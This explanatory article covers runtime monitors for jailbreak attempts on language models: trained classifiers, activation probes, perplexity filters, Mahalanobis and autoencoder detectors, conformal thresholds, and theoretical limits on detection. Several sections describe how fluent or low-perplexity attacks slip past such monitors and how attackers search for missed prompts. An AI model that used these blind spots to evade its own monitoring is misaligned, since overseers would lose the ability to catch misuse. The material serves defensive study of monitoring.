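# Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection for jailbreak attempts: detection limits and alert fatigue

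## What a runtime monitor does

Runtime monitoring automatically checks a language model's live traffic for misuse. Companies that offer models to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use it largely against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid, such as working malware or help with a biological weapon. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works for most forbidden requests in a domain. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker can reuse the same strategy for new requests.

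A runtime monitor is any automated check on live requests, responses or internal model states that can block an exchange, reroute it to another model or raise an alert. It supplements the refusals that developers train into the model.

### Why safety training leaves a gap

The journalist Kumari, in *Explained*, attributes the weakness of trained refusals to conflicting objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and be useful, but also to decline some instructions. An attacker disguises a forbidden request as a legitimate one. No training set covers every phrasing, and a prompt that failed once may succeed later because a model's output varies from run to run.

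OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often its models refuse adversarial prompts without the monitors used in production. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts and ran them against its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cybersecurity prompts and 10.3% of those on severe biological harm. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% and 98.2%. The attackers had aimed their prompts at earlier models, so the older model's scores look worse than its everyday behaviour would. Astra still failed to refuse about one cybersecurity prompt in twelve, and attackers can retry. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only a guide to how fast small failure rates add up. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model based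 on deep learning.

A monitor helps to the extent that it fails on different prompts from the model. In their survey of these systems, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define a successful jailbreak as one where the monitor returns "allow" and the model's response is nevertheless harmful. Both layers have to fail:

$$P(\text{jailbreak succeeds}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

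Suppose the model complies with 8.5% of attacks and the monitor misses 10%. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.85% of attacks succeed. If the monitor misses every attack the model complies with, 8.5% succeed, the same as with no monitor. This is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

### One request, from prompt to account

When a user sends a question to a chat service, the first check covers the prompt and everything else the model is about to read. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected applications, so text the user never typed can trigger a check. At OpenAI, a fast topical classifier decides whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner.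 This model sorts generated responses into a taxonomy of threats and blocks those in high-risk categories.

A check that flags a prompt can stop the exchange before the user receives any output, or send the request to a less capable model. But it can miss prompts that look harmless until the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that such attacks got past the company's earlier prompt checks.

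As the model processes text, each of its layers computes activations, a long list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline, a logistic regression trained on the activations of one layer using labelled examples. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

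The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. Only a party with access to the model's internals can use a probe, and OpenAI trains new probes for each model because activation patterns differ. In OpenAI's design, which it reserves for higher-risk uses, the service pauses its output to the user when a probe detects a suspicious pattern. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the service blocks it or lets it continue.

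The next check scores the response as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The output classifier did not have the prompt, so attackers could get responses that looked innocent on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that scores the prompt and then the response, batch by batch, alongside the conversation that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. But with only 2 vulnerabilities found, the 95% Poisson interval for the new design's true rate runs from about 0.001 to 0.03 per thousand queries. That range includes the old design's rate of 0.019, so the difference may be due to chance. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run, and users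 may still read part of a harmful response before the check stops it.

After the exchange, the provider can run slower analysis on whatever records it keeps. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as a layer beside its classifiers, access controls and safety training. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a defined level of risk to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. This review assesses the account, including its pattern of requests over time. OpenAI can add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, withdraw the most sensitive capabilities, suspend the account or ban it. These measures can't undo the exchange that raised the suspicion, but they affect later ones. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

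### Blocks and alerts

Each of these checks produces a score, and the monitor flags a request when the score exceeds a set threshold. The service can then act on the flag automatically or pass the case to a person.

An automatic block takes effect immediately, and its errors affect users. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the service downgraded the request to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Anthropic had expected mistakes like this. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that biological misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

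Rerouting makes a false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, with a notice naming the model that wrote it. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this in the categories where it reports its lowest false-positive rates, but harmless users who are wrongly refused in those categories still pay. They can at least see what happened and complain. Fable 5's restrictions on requests about building frontier language models were at first invisible to users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong tradeoff and that it would make the restrictions visible.

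An alert sends a case to a reviewer without interrupting the exchange. If the alert is false, the user may never learn of it, but it takes up the reviewer's time and leaves less attention for the next alert. Even a correct alert protects nobody until someone reads it and acts. Software can keep blocking at any volume of traffic, while the number of alerts a team can handle depends on its size.

Some flags lead directly to neither and instead trigger a second check. In a cascade, a first monitor that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to a second one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a monitor scores live requests without acting on them. The first monitor, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million requests,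 that is about 55,000 escalations, of which about 54,500 don't end in a refusal flag. Those escalations still use computing time, and they also delay the response if the design pauses the stream during the second check. OpenAI warns its customers that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Anomaly detectors and trained classifiers

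Runtime monitors are either anomaly detectors or trained classifiers. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it does not need examples of attacks. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, so people decide in advance what it should catch. Anthropic writes those decisions down as a "constitution", a set of rules that separate forbidden from permitted content, and develops the training data from it.

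Network security had a similar division long before language models. Signature-based intrusion detection compares traffic with recorded patterns of known attacks, so it misses attacks that nobody has recorded. Anomaly-based detection compares current activity with a profile of normal activity, so it may catch new attacks. However, it became known for high false-positive rates, and attackers could still evade it by staying close enough to the profile.

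A trained classifier is only loosely comparable to a list of signatures, because it generalises from its examples and can catch a rewording that no one has written down. It still depends on someone having supplied examples of roughly the right kind. An anomaly detector doesn't need such examples, but it measures how unusual a prompt is, which often doesn't match how harmful it is. A virologist's legitimate question may be full of rare terms, while a forbidden request may be short, polite and fluent. Early anomaly detectors scored a prompt by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues judge this method limited to attacks that contain unreadable strings. The blocking checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are trained classifiers.

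### Counting the errors

The same method of counting works for both families. As an invented example, suppose a monitor receives 1,000 harmless requests and 10 attacks, and its operator tries two thresholds.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged (of 10) | 6 | 9 |
| Attacks missed | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests passed | 995 | 950 |

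The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, which is 60% at the high threshold and 90% at the low one. Attacks it doesn't flag are misses, or false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, which rises from 0.5% at the high threshold to 5% at the low one. Lowering the threshold catches three more attacks but adds 45 false alarms. If the monitor itself doesn't change, a lower threshold can only add flags, so an operator who lowers it to reduce misses will get at least as many false alarms as before, and usually more.

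Two other measures depend on the mix of traffic. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly, and in this example it rises from 11 of 1,010 (1.1%) to 59 of 1,010 (5.8%). Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks, and it falls from 6 of 11 (55%) to 9 of 59 (15%). The base rate, the share of traffic that is an attack, is about 1% here. If attacks were rarer, the same error rates would give far lower precision. These measures are easy to confuse in published results. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate, which means the system would disturb few harmless users, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were attacks.

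Anthropic sets its boundary with a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks out of caution, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An operator can also ease the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks by building a better monitor. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier and retrained it, and biology-related reroutings fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

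A monitor's value depends on which attacks it misses and how much its false alarms burden the users it blocks and the reviewers it alerts. Attackers have an advantage because they can try prompts in private until one works, while the provider can only train on attacks it has noticed or thought of. In July 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by combining publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's testers found none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so the cost for those two models is above $14,200.

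## How an anomaly detector scores a request

An anomaly detector gives a request a higher score the more it differs from the reference set, a collection of harmless requests that the operator uses to represent normal traffic. Researchers have based these scores on how improbable the text is, where the model's activations lie, and how much error a small network trained to reproduce normal patterns makes.

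### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To compute perplexity, a detector runs the prompt through a language model, which need not be the one it protects, and records the probability of each token that actually came next. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign and exponentiates:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

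Here $t$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$. The quantity $-\log p$ measures how surprising a token is, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 scores about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 scores about 8. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

Perplexity depends much more on wording and spelling than on meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237, while misspelling it as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

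Perplexity filters for jailbreaks appeared in 2023, after Zou and colleagues published an automated attack that generates a gibberish-looking suffix and adds it to a forbidden request. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those they counted as real attacks were above 200. They also scored 79 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities like those of ordinary text.

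Alon and Kamfonas also collected about 175,000 harmless prompts, and some had perplexity scores ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Short prompts are prone to extreme scores because the score is averaged over few tokens, so one rare word can dominate it. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, which can distinguish long gibberish from short, unusual prompts. On held-out data it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 handwritten ones. The classifier also had to be trained on labelled attacks, and the main advantage of an anomaly detector is that it doesn't need them.

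In a long prompt, averaging has the opposite effect and can dilute a short improbable passage. For example, if a 200-token prompt has 180 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats and 20 improbable ones that average 8, the overall average is (180 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 200 = 3.5 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 33. Without the improbable tokens, the perplexity would be about 20, and plenty of harmless prompts score above 33. A detector that scores the 20 tokens on their own gets a perplexity of nearly 3,000.

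Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters, one that scores the whole prompt and one that splits it into ten-token windows and flags the prompt if any window scores too high. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Against suffix attacks on five small open models, the whole-prompt filter missed about 1% on one model and none on the other four, while the windowed filter missed none on any model. When they rebuilt the attack to lower its perplexity, it could almost always pass the whole-prompt filter, but the windowed filter still stopped between 68% and 83% of attacks, depending on the variant.

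The filters also flagged many harmless requests. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of requests on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. A windowed filter scores each prompt by its worst window, so a long harmless prompt is more likely to be flagged than a short one. Jain and colleagues called the loss of one harmless request in ten untenable, but thought the filter could serve as a first stage that passes suspicious prompts to other defences.

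*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, says that perplexity filters are appealing because legitimate inputs are rarely improbable, so the false-positive rate is low. The review cites Jain and colleagues, but their figures suggest that the rate is not low.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested the idea on a related threat, malicious instructions hidden in emails that an assistant reads for its user. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the attacks from two methods that produce readable text. Windows of 20 tokens worked best in these tests, compared with 10 for Jain and colleagues, so the right size seems to depend on the attacks. The researchers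 also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* extends the window idea by scoring individual tokens in context, but it still looks for improbable tokens, and a fluent attack may contain none.

### Mahalanobis distance

A fluent attack may still put the model into an unusual internal state. A Mahalanobis score measures how unusual that state is by the distance between the request's activations and those of harmless requests.

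To build the score, an operator runs $N$ harmless prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer after the last token of each. At that point the model has read the whole prompt but has written nothing. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, so each prompt becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The operator then computes the mean $\mu$ of these points $z_i$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

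$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

A new request with activations $z$ gets the score

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

The covariance matters because the same distance can be normal in one direction and extreme in another. Suppose a model had only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Request A has activations (2, 2) and request B has (2, −2). Both lie 2.83 from the mean in a straight line. But A follows the usual pattern and B breaks it. Along A's diagonal the harmless points have a variance of 1.9, and along B's diagonal the variance is only 0.1:

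$$D_M(A)=\sqrt{8/1.9}\approx 2.1 \qquad D_M(B)=\sqrt{8/0.1}\approx 8.9$$

Some detectors use a simpler version that divides each number by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this version to the change in activations from one layer to the next. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because the clearest signs of misbehaviour appear in directions that hardly vary on clean inputs, where even a small shift is many standard deviations. But the simpler version would give A and B the same score in the two-number example.

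The simpler version is attractive because a full covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 414 prompts, the sample shows no variation at all in at least 3,683 directions, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula breaks down. One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ so that every direction gets some variance:

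$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, and $\lambda$ sets the blend. Operators can also compress the activations to a few dozen or a few hundred dimensions before measuring distance.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) fitted a Mahalanobis detector to 414 harmless inputs, and no attacks, for a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector reached 0.994 across three collections of attacks, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM, an earlier anomaly detector. But the harmless test inputs came from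 the same benchmark as the 414 used for fitting. Detectors fitted only to harmless data tend to flag other harmless inputs as attacks because they are unfamiliar. To reduce this error, the paper also measures the distance to known attacks and scores each request by the difference between the two distances. An unfamiliar harmless input is far from both groups, so its distances partly cancel. Like Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, this version needs examples of attacks.

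A Mahalanobis detector can flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), one flagged 98.4% of harmless inputs in Swahili. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili samples to the reference data, it flagged 7.6%, and its overall detection of misbehaviour stayed about as high. An operator can therefore fix this kind of false alarm by adding a few samples, once someone has noticed it and confirmed that the inputs are harmless. However, a few attacks that slip into the reference data could also make similar attacks look normal.

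A detector can keep measuring after the model starts to answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) computes the distance at each step of the response and averages the activations over the last three tokens to steady the signal. This helps only if an attack produces unusual activations, but some families of attack partly overlap with harmless inputs in the projections in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

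### Reconstruction error

Mahalanobis distance treats normal activations as a single oval cloud, while an autoencoder can learn more complicated shapes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. If it trains only on harmless inputs, it learns to compress the patterns they share and tends to rebuild other patterns badly. The anomaly score is how much the rebuilt version differs from the original.

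Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector of this kind for three models. They trained a linear probe on each layer to estimate the probability that the model treats an input as unsafe, using 100 pairs of safe and openly unsafe inputs and no jailbreaks. They kept the layers where the probe was at least 90% accurate and represented each input as a list of probabilities, one per remaining layer. These probabilities are lower for jailbreaks than for openly unsafe requests, but on average still higher than for safe inputs.

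The autoencoder then learned to compress and rebuild the lists from 320 safe inputs. Its score is the squared difference between a list $S$ and its reconstruction $\hat S$:

$$\delta=\lVert \hat S-S\rVert_2^2$$

In an invented example with three layers, the detector might reconstruct a safe input's list of (0.05, 0.10, 0.08) as (0.06, 0.09, 0.08), an error of 0.0002. It might reconstruct an attack's list of (0.10, 0.80, 0.70) as (0.10, 0.20, 0.20), an error of 0.61.

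Liang and colleagues tested the detector on five kinds of attack not used in training, along with 400 harmless inputs from SEED-Bench, a benchmark for vision-language models. The average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 99.8% of each kind of attack. Scoring took between 0.25 and 0.62 seconds per input, depending on the model.

Most of this performance depended on the probes. With raw activations as input instead, the autoencoder's average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48 depending on the model. This is worse than chance, because the autoencoder rebuilt attacks more accurately than safe inputs more often than not. In these tests, anomaly detection worked only after labelled unsafe examples had narrowed the search to features related to safety, though those examples did not need to include jailbreaks.

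AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a working detector has to use a single threshold. Liang and colleagues set theirs at the 90th percentile of scores from about 200 harmless samples in another benchmark, MOAT. About one in ten similar harmless inputs will therefore score above the threshold, which would overwhelm reviewers on a busy service.

The rate on other harmless inputs can be very different. The paper's F1 scores, which combine precision and the true-positive rate, imply that the detector flagged only about 1% to 3% of the harmless inputs from SEED-Bench. When the researchers replaced those inputs with 400 harmless ones from MM-Vet2, a more demanding benchmark, the average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the average score of the harmless inputs was above the threshold on all three models. A few very high scores can pull up an average, so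 this alone doesn't show how many inputs the detector would flag.

For one model, CogVLM, the published figures imply a minimum false positive rate. The AUROC against one kind of attack was 0.891, so a randomly chosen harmless input outscored a randomly chosen attack about 11% of the time. Every one of those attacks scored more than four times the threshold, so at least about 11% of the harmless inputs must also have been above it. With the same detector and threshold, about 1% of the harmless inputs in SEED-Bench were above it.

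### Turning a score into a false-alarm rate

A perplexity of 1,000, a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 and a reconstruction error of 0.075 are on unrelated scales. None of them tells an operator how many harmless users a given threshold would disturb. A conformal p-value converts any such score into a rank among harmless requests. The operator sets aside $n$ harmless requests that played no part in fitting the detector, known as the calibration set, and computes their scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new request with score $s$ then gets

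$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator counts the calibration scores at least as large as the new request's score, plus one for the new request itself. If four of 999 calibration requests score at least as high, p = (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005.

If the new request is harmless and comes from the same traffic as the other 999, it is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking of all 1,000, so its chance of being in the top five is 5 in 1,000. An operator who flags every request with a p-value of 0.005 or less will therefore flag, on average, at most 0.5% of harmless requests. This guarantee holds for any score and any distribution of traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proves it for Mahalanobis scores in a related setting, where the calibration sets contain known families of attack instead of harmless traffic because the goal is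 to detect new families.

This guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but an operator draws one set and reuses it for every request. With 999 calibration scores and a cutoff of 0.005, the long-run false-alarm rate will be between about 0.16% and 1.0% for 95% of such sets. A larger set narrows this range. It also allows a stricter cutoff, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores. The 200 or so samples that Liang and colleagues used can't support a false-alarm rate much below 0.5%. A rate of 0.05%, which is the flag rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude's traffic, would require at least 1,999 calibration scores.

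The guarantee also no longer holds when harmless traffic stops resembling the calibration set. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest score in AdvBench, which means flagging only requests with the smallest possible p-value. AdvBench has well over 100 prompts, so this rule would flag less than 1% of similar traffic on average. On AlpacaEval, it flagged 6% to 9%. A service that opens in a new country or adds a feature for programmers may have a similar rise in flagged requests, and its operator would need new calibration data to restore the guarantee.

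Even on stable traffic, a conformal p-value does not guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch, because the counting argument does not involve attacks. A detector that gave every request a random score would satisfy the same false-alarm guarantee, and with a cutoff of 0.005 it would catch about 0.5% of attacks. A forbidden request whose score falls in the middle of the harmless range gets a p-value of about 0.5, so a cutoff loose enough to catch it would also flag about half of all harmless requests. Qian and colleagues' proof that their method detects a new family of attacks applies only if the family's scores are far enough from those of every known family. In their main test, the method raised no false alarms on 1,835 streams of prompts that each came from one known family, and it caught 46% of the streams in which a new family appeared.

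## Why quiet new attacks look normal

An anomaly score doesn't measure whether anyone has used a method before, or whether the answer would do harm. Anomaly detectors can therefore miss new attacks, though people often describe them as a defence against such attacks because they don't need examples of them.

### New, unusual and harmful

A request is new if the operator had no examples of its kind when building the monitor. It is unusual if its features are rare in the reference set, and it is harmful if the user is seeking something the safety rules forbid. A request can have any combination of these properties.

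| New | Unusual | Harmful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A forbidden request with a gibberish suffix in 2023, when the method first appeared |
| No | Yes | Yes | The same kind of request today |
| Yes | No | Yes | A forbidden request inside a fluent cover story of a kind nobody has recorded |
| No | No | Yes | A handwritten role-play jailbreak that has circulated on forums for years |
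| Yes | Yes | No | The first questions in Swahili after a service opens in Kenya |
| No | Yes | No | A page of equations, or a prompt that consists of one rare word |
| Yes | No | No | A plain question about a film that came out yesterday |
| No | No | No | A request for a pancake recipe |

An anomaly detector responds only to the property in the "unusual" column, so it tends to flag the gibberish, the Swahili and the equations, and to pass both the cover story and the recipe. The tests in the previous section showed false alarms on harmless Swahili inputs and misses on handwritten jailbreaks.

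An attack is no longer new once the operator has a copy of it, but it can still look normal. A perplexity filter would still let the next role-play jailbreak through even if the operator had hundreds of them on file.

Whether a request is unusual also depends on which features the monitor measures, since a prompt with ordinary perplexity can have rare activations. An attack is quiet for a given set of features if harmless requests often have similar values.

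### The ceiling on detection

The overlap between attacks and harmless traffic limits every detector that uses the same features. Let $P$ be the distribution of those features among harmless requests and $Q$ their distribution among attacks. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of feature values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,\bigl|Q(A)-P(A)\bigr|$$

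It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A detector flags every request whose features fall in some set $A$. Its false-positive rate is $a=P(A)$ and its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$, so

$$Q(A)=P(A)+\bigl[Q(A)-P(A)\bigr]\le a+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Flagging some requests at random doesn't get around this limit, because it only averages the rates of several such sets.

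Suppose an operator can accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the total variation distance is 0.98, a detector can catch at most 98.1% of attacks. If the distance is 0.05, no algorithm can catch more than 5.1%, and accepting ten times as many false alarms would raise that limit only to 6%.

In practice a detector may not get near the ceiling. Here is an invented example in which the only feature is the type of text:

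| Type of text | Harmless requests | Suffix attacks | Fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 96.0% | 1.0% | 91.0% |
| Code or rare languages | 3.9% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 98.1% | 0.1% |

For suffix attacks, the total variation distance is 0.98, and a detector that flags only gibberish catches 98.1% of them, which is exactly the ceiling. For fluent attacks, the distance is 0.05, which comes from their larger share of code and rare languages. The ceiling is 5.1%, but flagging gibberish catches only 0.1% of these attacks. The best an operator can do at this false-positive rate is to flag a random one in 39 of the requests that contain code or rare languages, which catches about 0.23% of fluent attacks. Flagging every such request would catch 8.9%, but it would also flag 3.9% of all harmless traffic.

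The ceiling also depends on which attacks make up $Q$. If a benchmark contains 98% suffix attacks and 2% fluent ones, the gibberish detector catches about 96% of the total, even though it catches only one fluent attack in a thousand.

### What richer features add

Adding a feature can't lower a detector's best possible performance, because the detector doesn't have to use it. It can improve that performance a great deal if the feature, alone or in combination with another, differs between attacks and harmless requests.

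For example, two normally distributed activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, might have a correlation of 0.9 on harmless requests and −0.9 on attacks. Each activation alone has the same distribution in both groups, so the total variation distance is 0 and a detector that uses only one can do no better than chance. When both activations are considered jointly, the distance is about 0.71.

Qian and colleagues found some evidence of this effect when they varied how far they compressed a model's activations before scoring them. On short streams of prompts, their detector caught 35% of new attack methods with 8 dimensions, 42% with 16 and 47% with 32, with no further gain at 64. The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences could be partly due to chance. But they also prove that if two attack methods differ only in the directions that the compression discards, no detector that uses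 the compressed activations can tell them apart.

Adding features can also make a real detector worse, even as it raises the best performance theoretically possible. The detector needs more reference data, and each irrelevant feature is another way for a harmless request to look unusual.

Some attacks will still look like normal use however much of the model's internal state the operator records. If a virologist and an attacker send the same question in the same context, the model computes the same activations for both. The operator could tell them apart only with information from outside the exchange, such as the account's history.

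### Detecting attacks without examples of them

An anomaly detector may fall well short of the best achievable detection rate, even when that rate is high. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best detector at any false-positive rate ranks requests by $q(x)/p(x)$, which is how much more common their features are among attacks than among harmless requests. An anomaly detector has an estimate of $p$ but not of $q$, so it ranks requests by how small $p(x)$ is. This gives the best ranking if attacks are spread evenly over the feature space, but it can fail badly if they cluster where harmless requests are common.

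Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on harmless requests, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on attacks. Attacks written by a language model might fit this pattern if they vary less than what people type. If both distributions are normal, the total variation distance between them is about 0.80, out of a maximum of 1. But a detector that flags the 0.1% of harmless requests furthest from the mean catches practically no attacks, and its AUROC is about 0.06, well below chance. With some examples of attacks, the operator could reverse the score and raise the AUROC to 0.94. The detector would still catch only about 1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because so many harmless requests also lie near the mean.

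Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) show in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that this problem doesn't come from errors in the estimate of $p$. (Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data.) They construct a deliberately wrong model of normal data, with probabilities proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, and prove that it can beat the exact model at detecting inputs from $q$. In one of their experiments, a partly trained model also detects outliers better than the true distribution does.

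Their paper examines an earlier finding from image recognition. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on. One explanation was that the house numbers really do lie in a region of high probability density, but the region is so small that samples almost never land there. Coin flips show how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, yet nearly every sequence that occurs has around 600 heads. Under this explanation, a detector could flag anything outside the "typical set", the region where almost all samples fall.

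Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation for images. It implies that sampling from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could eventually produce an image of a house number, which they find implausible even with infinitely many samples. They conclude that the models estimated the probabilities badly and that a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability.

That defence of anomaly detection is weaker for jailbreaks. A novelist might write the same elaborate scene that an attacker uses as a cover story, so the distributions of normal and attack prompts probably do overlap. A better model of normal traffic would fix the estimation errors but not the overlap. Liang and colleagues got below-chance results from an autoencoder on raw activations, which could reflect either problem.

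### What the impossibility theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no anomaly score works against every possible source of abnormal inputs. Their theorem covers detectors that judge one input at a time, even those that use the exact distribution of normal data. It assumes that the score gives the same value to some different inputs in normal traffic, which is true of practically any score that reduces a prompt to one number. For any such score, there is a source of abnormal inputs that the detector flags exactly as often as normal traffic.

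The proof shifts probability among inputs that share a score. For example, ordinary users might send 1,000 different prompts equally often, all with the same score. Another source might send only one of those prompts, as often as ordinary users send all 1,000 combined, and otherwise match ordinary traffic. The traffic would differ, but the scores would have the same distribution, so any threshold would flag both sources at the same rate.

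This theorem shows that undetectable sources exist, but not that real jailbreaks are among them. It mainly means that a claim to detect "unknown attacks" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones. An attacker who can test prompts against a monitor may also search for prompts it misses.

A second theorem in the same paper concerns overlap. If abnormal inputs sometimes fall where normal inputs also occur, every detector has some chance of error, even with exact knowledge of normal data. The theorem gives no size for that error, but rearranging the ceiling does:

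$$\text{false-positive rate}+\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

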